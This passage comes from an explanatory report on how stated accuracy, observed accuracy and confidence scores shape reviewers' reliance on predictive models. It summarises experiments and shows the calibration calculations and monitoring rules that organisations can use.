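Stating the accuracy made no detectable difference to agreement or switching. People's final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it and 48% with an analogy. Some participants' comments suggest how an analogy can go wrong. One person distrusted the model because they thought forecasts were usually mistaken, and others did not know how punctual French trains were. In a follow-up experiment, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn, and their reliance did not differ between the analogies. That experiment had no group without analogies, so it could not test whether analogies make decisions worse.

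He and colleagues point out that their result is consistent with the speed-dating experiment, where only stated accuracies of 90% and 95% made a difference. But their sample may also have been too small to detect an effect. They chose its size to detect an eta squared of about 0.059, which is nearly as large as the effect in the speed-dating experiment across the whole range from no stated accuracy to 95%. Stating an accuracy of 75% rather than none probably has a much smaller effect.

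They suspect that people relied too little on the model because they overestimated their own skill at judging loans. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on detecting lies, offers some support for the idea. Its 545 participants, all in the United States, read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. They guessed which one was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and chose which of the two guesses to submit.

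Different groups read different sets of five transcripts, on which the AI was right once, twice or three times. About half the participants learned the AI's score before choosing. In the groups where the AI was right three times out of five, or 60% of the time, people were on average about 60% confident in their own first guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes they are right 60% of the time has little reason to switch to the AI's answer after learning that it is also right 60% of the time.

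The table shows how often people switched to the AI's guess, as a share of all transcripts, and how often their final guesses were right.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, score not shown | Switched, score shown | Final guess right, score not shown | Final guess right, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People switched less when they learned that the AI was right 20% or 40% of the time, but a stated accuracy of 60% had no significant effect. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and the average answer was about three right out of five, so the 60% score was close to what they expected.

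This suggests that a stated accuracy changes reliance when it differs from what people already assume, which would explain most of these results. In the speed-dating experiment, people who read that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved like people who read no figure, and only the higher figures had an effect. The 75% in the loan experiment may also have been close to what participants expected. The hotel-review experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because stating 50% accuracy on its own should have reduced reliance but increased it. An organisation could ask a few reviewers how accurate they expect the model to be before deciding whether a figure is likely to change reliance. It should not use the same people to measure reliance, because Bhattacharya and colleagues found that asking this question before people chose could alter how often they switched.

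The evidence that disclosure improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduced switching. Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise that, with the 20% AI, people who did not know its score lost 5 percentage points of accuracy by switching, while people who knew it lost nothing. But the uninformed group happened to be more accurate before seeing the AI's guesses, at about 31% against 25%, so the two groups ended up with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. Informed people's final guesses were significantly better than those of uninformed people only with the 40% AI.

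The disclosure was also more informative than any an organisation could give about live cases, because it gave the AI's score on the same five transcripts that participants were judging. Even so, people who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time switched to its guess in 14% of transcripts, although choosing a contestant at random would have been right 33% of the time.

### How much a gap should change beliefs

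Reviewers can sometimes judge a model's accuracy without being told it. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a system that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Participants weren't told the system's accuracy, yet they trusted the more accurate systems more, and accuracy affected their trust more than explanations did. They could see for themselves whether a label was sensible. Somebody predicting whether a defendant will reoffend cannot check a prediction until the outcome is known, and must rely on the stated accuracy and any summary of past results.

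Suppose that the stated accuracy is 90%, but the model gets only 16 of a reviewer's first 20 cases right, which is 80%. If the model's true accuracy is *a* and the cases are a random sample, the probability that it gets exactly *k* out of *n* right is

*P*(*k*) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *a*ᵏ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The probability of 16 or fewer correct is about 13%. A model that really is 90% accurate will therefore do this badly in about one of every eight sets of 20, so the reviewer has little reason to doubt the stated figure. Yin and colleagues' experiments used an observed accuracy of 55%, or 11 of 20. The probability of 11 or fewer correct is about 0.006%, or one in 17,000, which is very hard to explain by chance.

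How far the reviewer's belief should move also depends on what else might be true. Suppose that the reviewer is 99% sure that the model's accuracy is 90% in their own cases and thinks there is a 1% chance that something has gone wrong and it is only 60%. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result at 60% ÷ probability of the result at 90%).

If a model has a stated accuracy of 90%, and there is a 1% chance that something has gone wrong and its accuracy is only 60%, then a result of exactly 11 correct out of 20 raises that chance to about 97%, because the result is about 3,000 times as likely at 60% as at 90%. Exactly 16 correct is less likely at 60% than at 90%, so it lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.4%. However, 16 correct would also be quite normal for a model with 80% accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, so the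 result is poor evidence for or against a stated accuracy of 90%.

By this standard, participants in the second speed-dating experiment were right to give little weight to a stated accuracy of 90% after seeing a summary with 55% correct. But they responded differently to a surprisingly good summary. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 20 out of 20 right only about 0.004% of the time, so a perfect summary is about as strong evidence against a stated accuracy of 60% as 11 of 20 correct is against one of 90%. People who had read 60% and then saw 100% still followed the model less than people who had read 90%. Some caution may have been reasonable, since someone who rejects the 60% figure need not conclude that the model is as good as one with a stated accuracy of 90%.

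Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model if it does badly on the first few cases they see. With many reviewers, this will almost certainly happen to some. If 50 reviewers each see a separate set of 20 cases from a model that is 90% accurate, on average six or seven of them will see 16 or fewer correct predictions. If each reviewer saw a summary of only their own cases, they would rely on the same model to different degrees by chance. The organisation would do better to pool the results, because 1,000 cases would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 2 percentage points.

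Twenty cases are enough to reveal a collapse in a model's accuracy but not a moderate decline. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, an organisation needs about 85 cases with known outcomes. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it needs about 315.

### Why accuracy in use differs from accuracy in tests

When a model's accuracy in use differs from its stated accuracy by more than chance would explain, the reviewers' cases usually differ from the test cases. For example, a model might be correct for 90% of first offenders and 70% of people with earlier convictions. If the test data contain equal numbers of each, its stated accuracy is 80%. In an office where four out of five defendants have earlier convictions, its accuracy falls to 74%, although it is just as accurate for each group as it was in the test.

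Organisations can create this gap by how they assign cases. If easy cases go through automatically and reviewers see only the difficult ones, the model will look less accurate to them than it is overall. The overall accuracy and the accuracy on difficult cases can both be correct, but only the latter is relevant to the reviewers' work.

Accuracy can also change over time. After a change in policing or sentencing, the facts that used to predict reoffending may predict it less well. Staff may start to record a fact differently, so that the same entry no longer means the same thing. The stated accuracy can even be too high from the beginning, if the developers tried many versions of the model and chose the one that did best on the test data. Part of that version's advantage was probably luck, which will not carry over to new cases.

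Observed accuracy can also be misleading, because some outcomes never become known. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a defendant who stays in prison cannot reoffend in the community. Accuracy calculated from the remaining cases leaves out the people the organisation rejected or detained, and the model may be more or less accurate for them.

### What to state and when to revise it

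The organisation first has to choose a metric. Overall accuracy can make a useless model look good. If only 10% of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 90% of the time but identifies no reoffenders. Stating accuracy separately for each kind of prediction is more useful, because the reviewer can see which kind the model has made.

For example, suppose that 300 out of 1,000 defendants reoffend. The model predicts reoffending for 250 defendants and is right about 150 of them, and it predicts no reoffending for the other 750 and is right about 600. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but it is right 60% of the time when it predicts reoffending and 80% of the time when it predicts no reoffending. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time in both groups should follow the model when it predicts no reoffending and use their own judgement when it predicts reoffending. The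 final decisions would then be right for 775 defendants. If told only the overall accuracy, this reviewer would have followed every prediction and been right about 750.

The statement should also describe the people on whom the developers tested the model. Yin and colleagues suggest giving users a summary of the test data, so that they can judge when the stated accuracy is likely to hold. Users may not be able to judge this from the summary alone. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people choosing between models paid more attention to the amount of training data than to its relevance. It may therefore help to explain what the summary implies, for example that the model's accuracy for people under 21 is uncertain because the test included few of them.

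The number of test cases shows how precise the accuracy figure is. If a model gets 450 of 500 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 87% to 92%. If it gets 45 of 50 right, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Most reviewers don't need the interval on the screen, but the organisation needs it to decide whether later results contradict the stated figure. The date of the test cases also matters because an old test may not reflect the people now under review.

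A statement that follows this advice might read: "We tested the model on 500 people released in this county in 2023. It was correct for 7 out of every 10. Reviewers who judged the same people without the model were correct for 6 out of every 10." The phrase "out of every 10" is based on Lai and Tan's finding, and the comparison with reviewers is based on Yin and colleagues' analysis. Both come from 2019 experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers judged hotel reviews and speed dates, so an organisation should test the wording on its own reviewers.

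Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as many medical devices.

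The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, and Article 15 does not require that organisation to display the accuracy next to each prediction. The provider's figure may come from a different population, so the organisation still has to check how accurate the model is in its own cases.

An organisation should decide in advance what result would make it revise the stated accuracy, so that it does not react to every bad week. For a stated accuracy of 90%, one workable rule is to investigate whenever the model gets 83 or fewer right out of 100 new cases with known outcomes. This happens in only about 2% of batches if the true accuracy is still 90%, but in about 81% if it has fallen to 80%. An organisation that checks one batch a month still has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should follow any alarm with a larger check before changing the figure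 that reviewers see.

Such a rule works only as fast as the outcomes arrive. If the model predicts reoffending within two years, an accuracy calculated in October 2026 can cover only people released by October 2024. The organisation could not yet tell from outcomes whether the model had become less accurate for people released later. It can watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the mix of defendants or in how often the model predicts reoffending, and warn reviewers that the stated accuracy may no longer apply.

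## Showing a confidence score with each prediction

Unlike stated accuracy, a confidence score can help reviewers decide which predictions to question. But final decisions improve only if reviewers also do better than the model when its score is low. In one frequently cited experiment they did not, so the scores did not make their decisions more accurate, even though they relied more on the model when its score was higher.

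### Where the score comes from

Many models that make yes-or-no predictions calculate a probability for each answer, and the higher of the two becomes the confidence score. If a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending, it predicts that the defendant will not reoffend, with a confidence score of 0.70.

Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment used four kinds of model. The neural network, random forest and naive Bayes classifier supplied probabilities directly. The fourth, a support vector machine, instead places each case on one side of a boundary, at some distance from it. Rechkemmer and Yin converted that distance into a probability using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to cases with known outcomes.

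A language model that answers in free text has no single probability for its answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three substitutes. Developers can use the probability the model gave each word as it generated the answer, ask the model to state a confidence score, or ask the same question several times and measure how closely the answers agree. Word probabilities can mislead, since a word may have a low probability only because another word would have done as well. Villavicencio and colleagues also warn that scores from current methods often stay high when the answer is wrong.

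### Checking the scores

To check confidence calibration, an analyst groups test cases by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *n*) × |share correctᵦ − average scoreᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in group *b* and *n* is the total. Here is the calculation for an invented model and 1,000 test cases.

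| Score | Cases | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.0060 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.0210 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 | | 0.0440 |

The ECE is 0.044, so the scores are off by 4.4 percentage points on average, but the gap is largest in the group that reviewers are least likely to question. An average score of 0.95 implies 15 wrong predictions among those 300 cases, and there were 36. ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so the analyst should keep the whole table.

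In a small group of test cases, a model's confidence scores can differ from its measured accuracy by chance. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and the model is right 80% of the time in some group, the gap will average about 7 percentage points with 20 test cases and about 2 with 300.

To be useful, confidence scores must be well calibrated, and they must also differ between correct and wrong predictions, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. A model can be calibrated without being sensitive. If it is right 80% of the time and attaches a score of 0.80 to every prediction, its ECE is zero, but the reviewer learns nothing beyond the stated accuracy. Real models vary considerably in sensitivity. On the 40 speed-dating cases in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the correlation between a prediction's score and its correctness was 0.64 for the neural network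 but between 0.18 and 0.28 for the other three models, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few cases.

### When a score can improve decisions

Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 predictions a score of 0.9 and the other 40 a score of 0.65, and both scores are accurate. The model gets 54 of the first group right and 26 of the second, 80 in all. Two reviewers, A and B, are each right in 68 of the 100 cases when they work alone, but they do well on different cases.

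| | Score 0.9 (60 cases) | Score 0.65 (40 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Reviewer A alone | 38 | 30 | 68 |
| Reviewer B alone | 46 | 22 | 68 |
| Model decides at 0.9, A decides at 0.65 | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Model decides at 0.9, B decides at 0.65 | 54 | 22 | 76 |

Reviewer A is right 75% of the time in the low-score cases, and leaving those cases to A raises the total from 80 to 84. Reviewer B is right only 55% of the time there, and the total falls to 76. Both reviewers use the scores in the same way, and an overall test of their skill would not distinguish them. The change in the number of correct decisions is

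number of low-score cases × (reviewer's accuracy in those cases − the model's accuracy in those cases).

A prediction with a score of 0.65 is still right about two times in three, so a low score alone does not justify overriding it. The reviewer's own judgement would have to be right more often than that.

If B's mistakes in the low-score cases are unrelated to the model's, B overrides about 8 of the 14 wrong predictions there, but also about 12 of the 26 correct ones. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch would make B look like a useful check, because that count leaves out the correct predictions B overrides. Neither reviewer catches any of the 6 wrong predictions with a score of 0.9, because nobody questions those predictions under this arrangement.

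Before building a display, an organisation can check whether its reviewers are more accurate than the model on cases where the model's scores are low. This requires closed cases that reviewers have judged without the model, sorted by the model's score. If the reviewers are less accurate than the model even where its scores are lowest, showing the scores cannot help them choose when to use their own judgement. Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 65% takes a few hundred low-score cases.

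### Reliance that follows the scores

This disappointing result comes from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether a person in the 1994 United States census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Next to each fact, the workers saw how many out of 10 people with that attribute earned more than $50,000, which gave them some of the knowledge an expert might have.

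Participants first did 20 practice cases and learned the outcome of each. They then did 40 more, again learning every outcome. In each of these, they recorded their own answer before choosing between it and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. Zhang and colleagues drew eight of the 40 cases from each of five bands of confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so every participant saw the full range. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities closely matched actual outcomes.

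Half the participants saw the score, which told them the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The experiment also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction or had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without knowing its answer. Some participants worked with a model that did not use marital status, and they knew that they had this information and the model did not. These three variations made eight combinations, with nine people in each.

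Showing scores helped people adjust their trust in the model from case to case. People who saw scores switched to the model's prediction more often overall, but mainly when the score was above 80%. Scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, though below 60% people seemed to follow the model slightly less than those who saw no score. Participants without scores followed the model about equally often in all five confidence bands, even though they learned the outcome of every case. The pattern was the same whether or not people could see the prediction before deciding.

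Showing confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants' own answers were right 65% of the time and the model's 75%, and participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest. Low scores did not help because participants' own judgement was no better than the model's in those cases. High scores led participants to follow the model more often, but this changed few decisions because they had usually given the same answer already. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also interprets the result as a failure of people and the model to complement each other.

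The extra fact about marital status did not change this. Marital status was the most informative of the eight facts, but it probably gave people little advantage. The model was right 83% of the time on test data without it and 84% with it, which suggests that the other seven facts already provided most of the same useful information.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Chance alone makes one person's accuracy on 40 such cases vary by 6 or 7 percentage points, so comparing two groups of 36 people could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 or 5 points. If people disagree with the model in, say, one of the eight highest-scoring cases, even a large increase in switching to its prediction there would raise overall accuracy by about 1 point. People were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, which is a better reason to doubt the benefit than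 the lack of a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues expect scores to be more useful when the person has knowledge that the model lacks, but their experiment did not create that situation.

### Scores beside stated and observed accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' participants saw no stated accuracy. The 1,224 people in Rechkemmer and Yin's 2022 speed-dating experiment saw the stated accuracy, confidence scores and, halfway through, the summary of observed accuracy. Each participant's scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. All eight groups saw the same yes-or-no predictions in the second 20 cases.

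The table gives the effect of each kind of information in those second 20 cases as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. With a *d* of 0.75, the average person in the higher group exceeds about 77% of the lower group.

| Comparison | Belief that predictions were correct | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
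| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, but did not reliably make people switch to them. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching. Stated accuracy increased switching mainly among people who had also seen a good summary, much as Yin and colleagues had found. Scores also affected belief more than behaviour before people saw the summary. Among people whose model got 11 of the first 20 predictions right, high scores had an effect of 0.72 on belief and 0.15 on switching, and the effect on switching was not clearly different from zero.

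Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that the effect on belief is partly an artefact, because participants stated their belief as a number between 0 and 1 just after reading a score on the same scale and may have used the score as a starting point. Alternatively, people may switch to the model's prediction only once their belief passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief changes few decisions.

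These results don't show whether people rely more on high-score predictions than on low-score ones, because each participant saw only high scores or only low scores. For a participant who sees only scores between 0.8 and 1, the scores are effectively another statement of how good the model is in general. The experiment compared three influences on average trust, and confidence scores were the weakest. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people rely on some predictions more than others, and found that they did.

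This explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments, but probably not all of it. If people judged each score on its own, a score of 0.9 should have prompted more switching than one of 0.65 in both experiments. It did so only in the experiment where the same person saw both scores. People may therefore judge a score by comparing it with others they have seen, which is hard when the scores are all alike. Or the accuracy figures on the screen may have drawn attention away from the scores. An experiment that showed each person a full range of scores, with and without a stated accuracy, could distinguish between these explanations.

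Participants in some groups also had good reason to disregard the scores. If a model's scores are all at least 0.8 and are accurate, it has at most about a 1% chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, yet half the people shown high scores received a summary reporting such a result. Zhang and colleagues' participants had accurate scores and could see from 20 practice cases that the scores were informative.

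### Experts with several models

Confidence scores had little influence on experienced quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), although nearly all the conditions seemed to favour their use. In two tournaments, 23 players worked in teams with AI agents built on language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players knew the game well, competed for prizes, and often knew things that the agents did not. Teams were right 43% of the time on their first answers and 82% on their final answers, while an agent chosen at random was right 59% of the time.

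Gor and colleagues report that confidence was not a strong predictor of whether teams switched, though they give no figure for the relationship's strength. An observer coded the reasons teams gave while they deliberated. Teams relied mostly on agreement between the two agents and on their own knowledge, and cited confidence in only about 2% of decisions. When they did choose by confidence, they were right about half the time, but there were too few of these decisions to give a reliable rate. The more detailed of the paper's two counts implies 11 such decisions, of which 6 were correct.

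The players were probably right to give the scores little weight. The scores came from sixteen agents built by different people, and 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. On one question, an agent named carbon as the element midway between boron and fluorine with 93% confidence, while its teammate correctly named nitrogen with 87%. When players and agents disagreed, using the scores to choose an answer was barely better than chance. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all agents' scores on a common scale, which matters for any organisation whose reviewers see output from more than one model. The study did not assign scores at random, so we cannot tell from it how the same players would have treated better scores.

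### Choosing a format

People interpret percentage confidence scores differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about displays that gave an answer a confidence score of 85% or 30%. Some took the score as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a high score meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

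Zhang and colleagues' wording avoids most of these readings because it describes what happened in similar cases. For example, a reviewer of defendants might see "The model was right for 13 of every 20 people with this score". The recommendation rests on interviews with eight people and one 2020 experiment on income predictions. Neither compared this wording with a percentage alone.

Warren and colleagues compared formats in an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The displays included labels, percentages, bubbles, sources and wording that varied in confidence. Confidence and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the display. The experiment measured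 opinions rather than reliance, so it provides little evidence about which format leads to better decisions.

Words such as "likely" or "very confident" are easier to read than numbers, but Warren and colleagues cite several studies in which people differed widely over what such words mean. Phrasing can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate, as would happen if their average trust fell. An organisation that replaces usable numbers with words loses precision, and the evidence shows no compensating gain in accuracy.

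A model that predicts a quantity can show a range. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. For seven days, the drivers could use a tool that recommended hours to work and estimated their earnings. The first version showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly average with daily averages. The third added a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The fourth showed the same range with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

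Before using the tool, drivers who saw the range rated their trust at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the plain average and 3.4 for the range with cautious wording. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making error more visible. After a week, trust no longer differed significantly between versions. Drivers relied on the tool more when it showed daily estimates or the cautiously worded range than when it showed the plain average, although trust in the first two versions was low.

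These results are weak guidance for people who review predictions. Only 33 drivers finished the week, and Chen and colleagues counted people as relying on the tool if they meant to keep using it and completed the next day's survey, so the measure partly reflects who dropped out. The ranges also described earnings rather than the chance that a prediction was correct. Interviews showed that ranges can cause practical problems, since three drivers paid particular attention to the optimistic end and one lost trust because the pessimistic end seemed implausibly low. Like scores, ranges should be checked against actual outcomes, about 80% of which should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

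More detail about where a model is uncertain does not always make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, so the scores partly replaced the checking they should have encouraged. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

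The simplest display is a flag on uncertain cases. It doesn't distinguish a score of 0.85 from one of 0.95, but this may matter little, since Zhang and colleagues' participants responded mainly to whether a score was above or below about 80%. However, reviewers may read a flag as advice to override the model. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A flag should therefore come with the model's accuracy in flagged cases, and the threshold should depend on how accurate the reviewers are. In the 100-case example, reviewer A should see a flag on the 40 cases with a score of 0.65. Reviewer B is less accurate than the model even in those cases, so flagging them could lead B to override the model and make more errors.

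## Dealing with confidence scores that are too high or too low

An organisation that finds its model's confidence scores too high or too low can correct them before reviewers see them, warn reviewers about the error, or leave reviewers to learn from outcomes what the scores mean. Correcting the scores is usually best, because warnings have had mixed effects in experiments and learning takes more feedback than most reviewers get. Some researchers have instead deliberately made fairly accurate scores less accurate, to persuade people to follow a good model more often.

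### Correcting the scores

The table used to check confidence calibration can also be used to correct the scores. The display can show the share of correct predictions in each group instead of the raw score. In the previous section's example, reviewers would see 0.88 for every prediction with a raw score above 0.9. Isotonic regression is a more flexible version of this method. It fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls, so a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score.

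In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried several methods for correcting the confidence scores of neural networks that predicted rain in Australia and loan repayment. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

If the raw scores don't separate correct predictions from wrong ones, the corrected scores won't either. Isotonic regression can also fit chance patterns in a small sample, so the analyst should check the corrected scores on cases that were not used to fit the correction. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) recommends calibrating the model's confidence before the reviewer's. Going with whichever is more confident, the model or the reviewer, makes sense only if both are well calibrated.

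### What a warning does

People who never learn whether predictions were correct seldom notice that confidence scores are too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people on Prolific to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its confidence scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photographs without being told the correct answers, only 29% of the people shown the low scores and 26% of those shown the high scores recognised that the scores didn't match the AI's accuracy. Most thought the scores were about right.

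Participants then judged 30 more photographs. In a second experiment, another 126 people also read during the practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, learned the outcome of each practice case, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. The table compares how often people adopted the AI's advice and how much their accuracy improved over their first answers.

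| Average score | Adopted advice, no help | Adopted advice, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Scores that were 10 points too high or too low lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. This effect on behaviour was much clearer than the one Rechkemmer and Yin found, perhaps because their participants also saw the model's stated accuracy. Without the extra help, Li and colleagues' participants had little except the scores to judge how good the AI was.

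About three quarters of the people who read, as help, that the scores were wrong recognised this afterwards. With the overconfident AI, people who got this help followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, so their accuracy hardly improved. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were just as accurate. With the underconfident AI, the help made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

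The warning may have failed partly because it didn't show people how much to adjust the AI's confidence scores. It gave the example of an overconfident AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the practice outcomes, and Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

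A warning would be more useful if it included how often predictions with each score are right. But an organisation that knows this can usually correct the scores itself, so that reviewers don't have to. A warning makes more sense if the organisation cannot change the software, in which case it could give reviewers a conversion table.

Telling people how reliable a model is in general may do little to change how they use its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the United States to estimate the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation without a confidence score. Only some participants read how the AI had learned the task and how often it was right. Both groups revised their estimates in much the same way, and changed them most when the AI contradicted an estimate they had been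 very sure of.

### Learning from outcomes

People can learn to reinterpret misleading scores if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people through Prolific for 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the colour the AI judged most numerous and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and learned the answer immediately. Each correct judgement earned a cent.

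In fact, there were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the animation was no help, and people could beat chance only by learning what the scores meant. Always judging the AI correct would not beat chance either, because it counted as correct in about half the trials.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four confidence patterns. The typical scores in the table are medians calculated from their settings.

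| Pattern | Typical score when correct | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People shown overconfident scores got better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones, not just more suspicious. Their error detection rate rose from 38% to 81%, and by the end they overrode only 8% of correct predictions, counting any judgment that the AI was wrong as an override. Sensitivity (*d′*) increased in all four groups.

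Participants found reversed scores much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of that group as non-learners, compared with less than 15% of each other group. Non-learners were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. This cut-off is rough, since somebody guessing at random would score above 60% about 13% of the time. An organisation could create partly reversed scores by accident. If a screen labels the probability of reoffending as "confidence", the model's most certain predictions of no reoffending will show the lowest numbers.

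Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that uses log-odds. The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. If the AI shows a confidence score *c*, the person believes it is correct with probability *v*, where

ln[*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × ln[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)].

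The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which determines the person's belief when the score is 50%. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts every score as stated, someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less as its score rises. On average, participants started with a *b* of about 0.6 and a *w* of about 0.7, so they believed that an AI showing 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time.

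After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it was wrong, with the belief *v*. The difference changes both values:

new *b* = *b* + *α*ᵦ × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*𝓌 × (*g* − *v*) × ln[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)].

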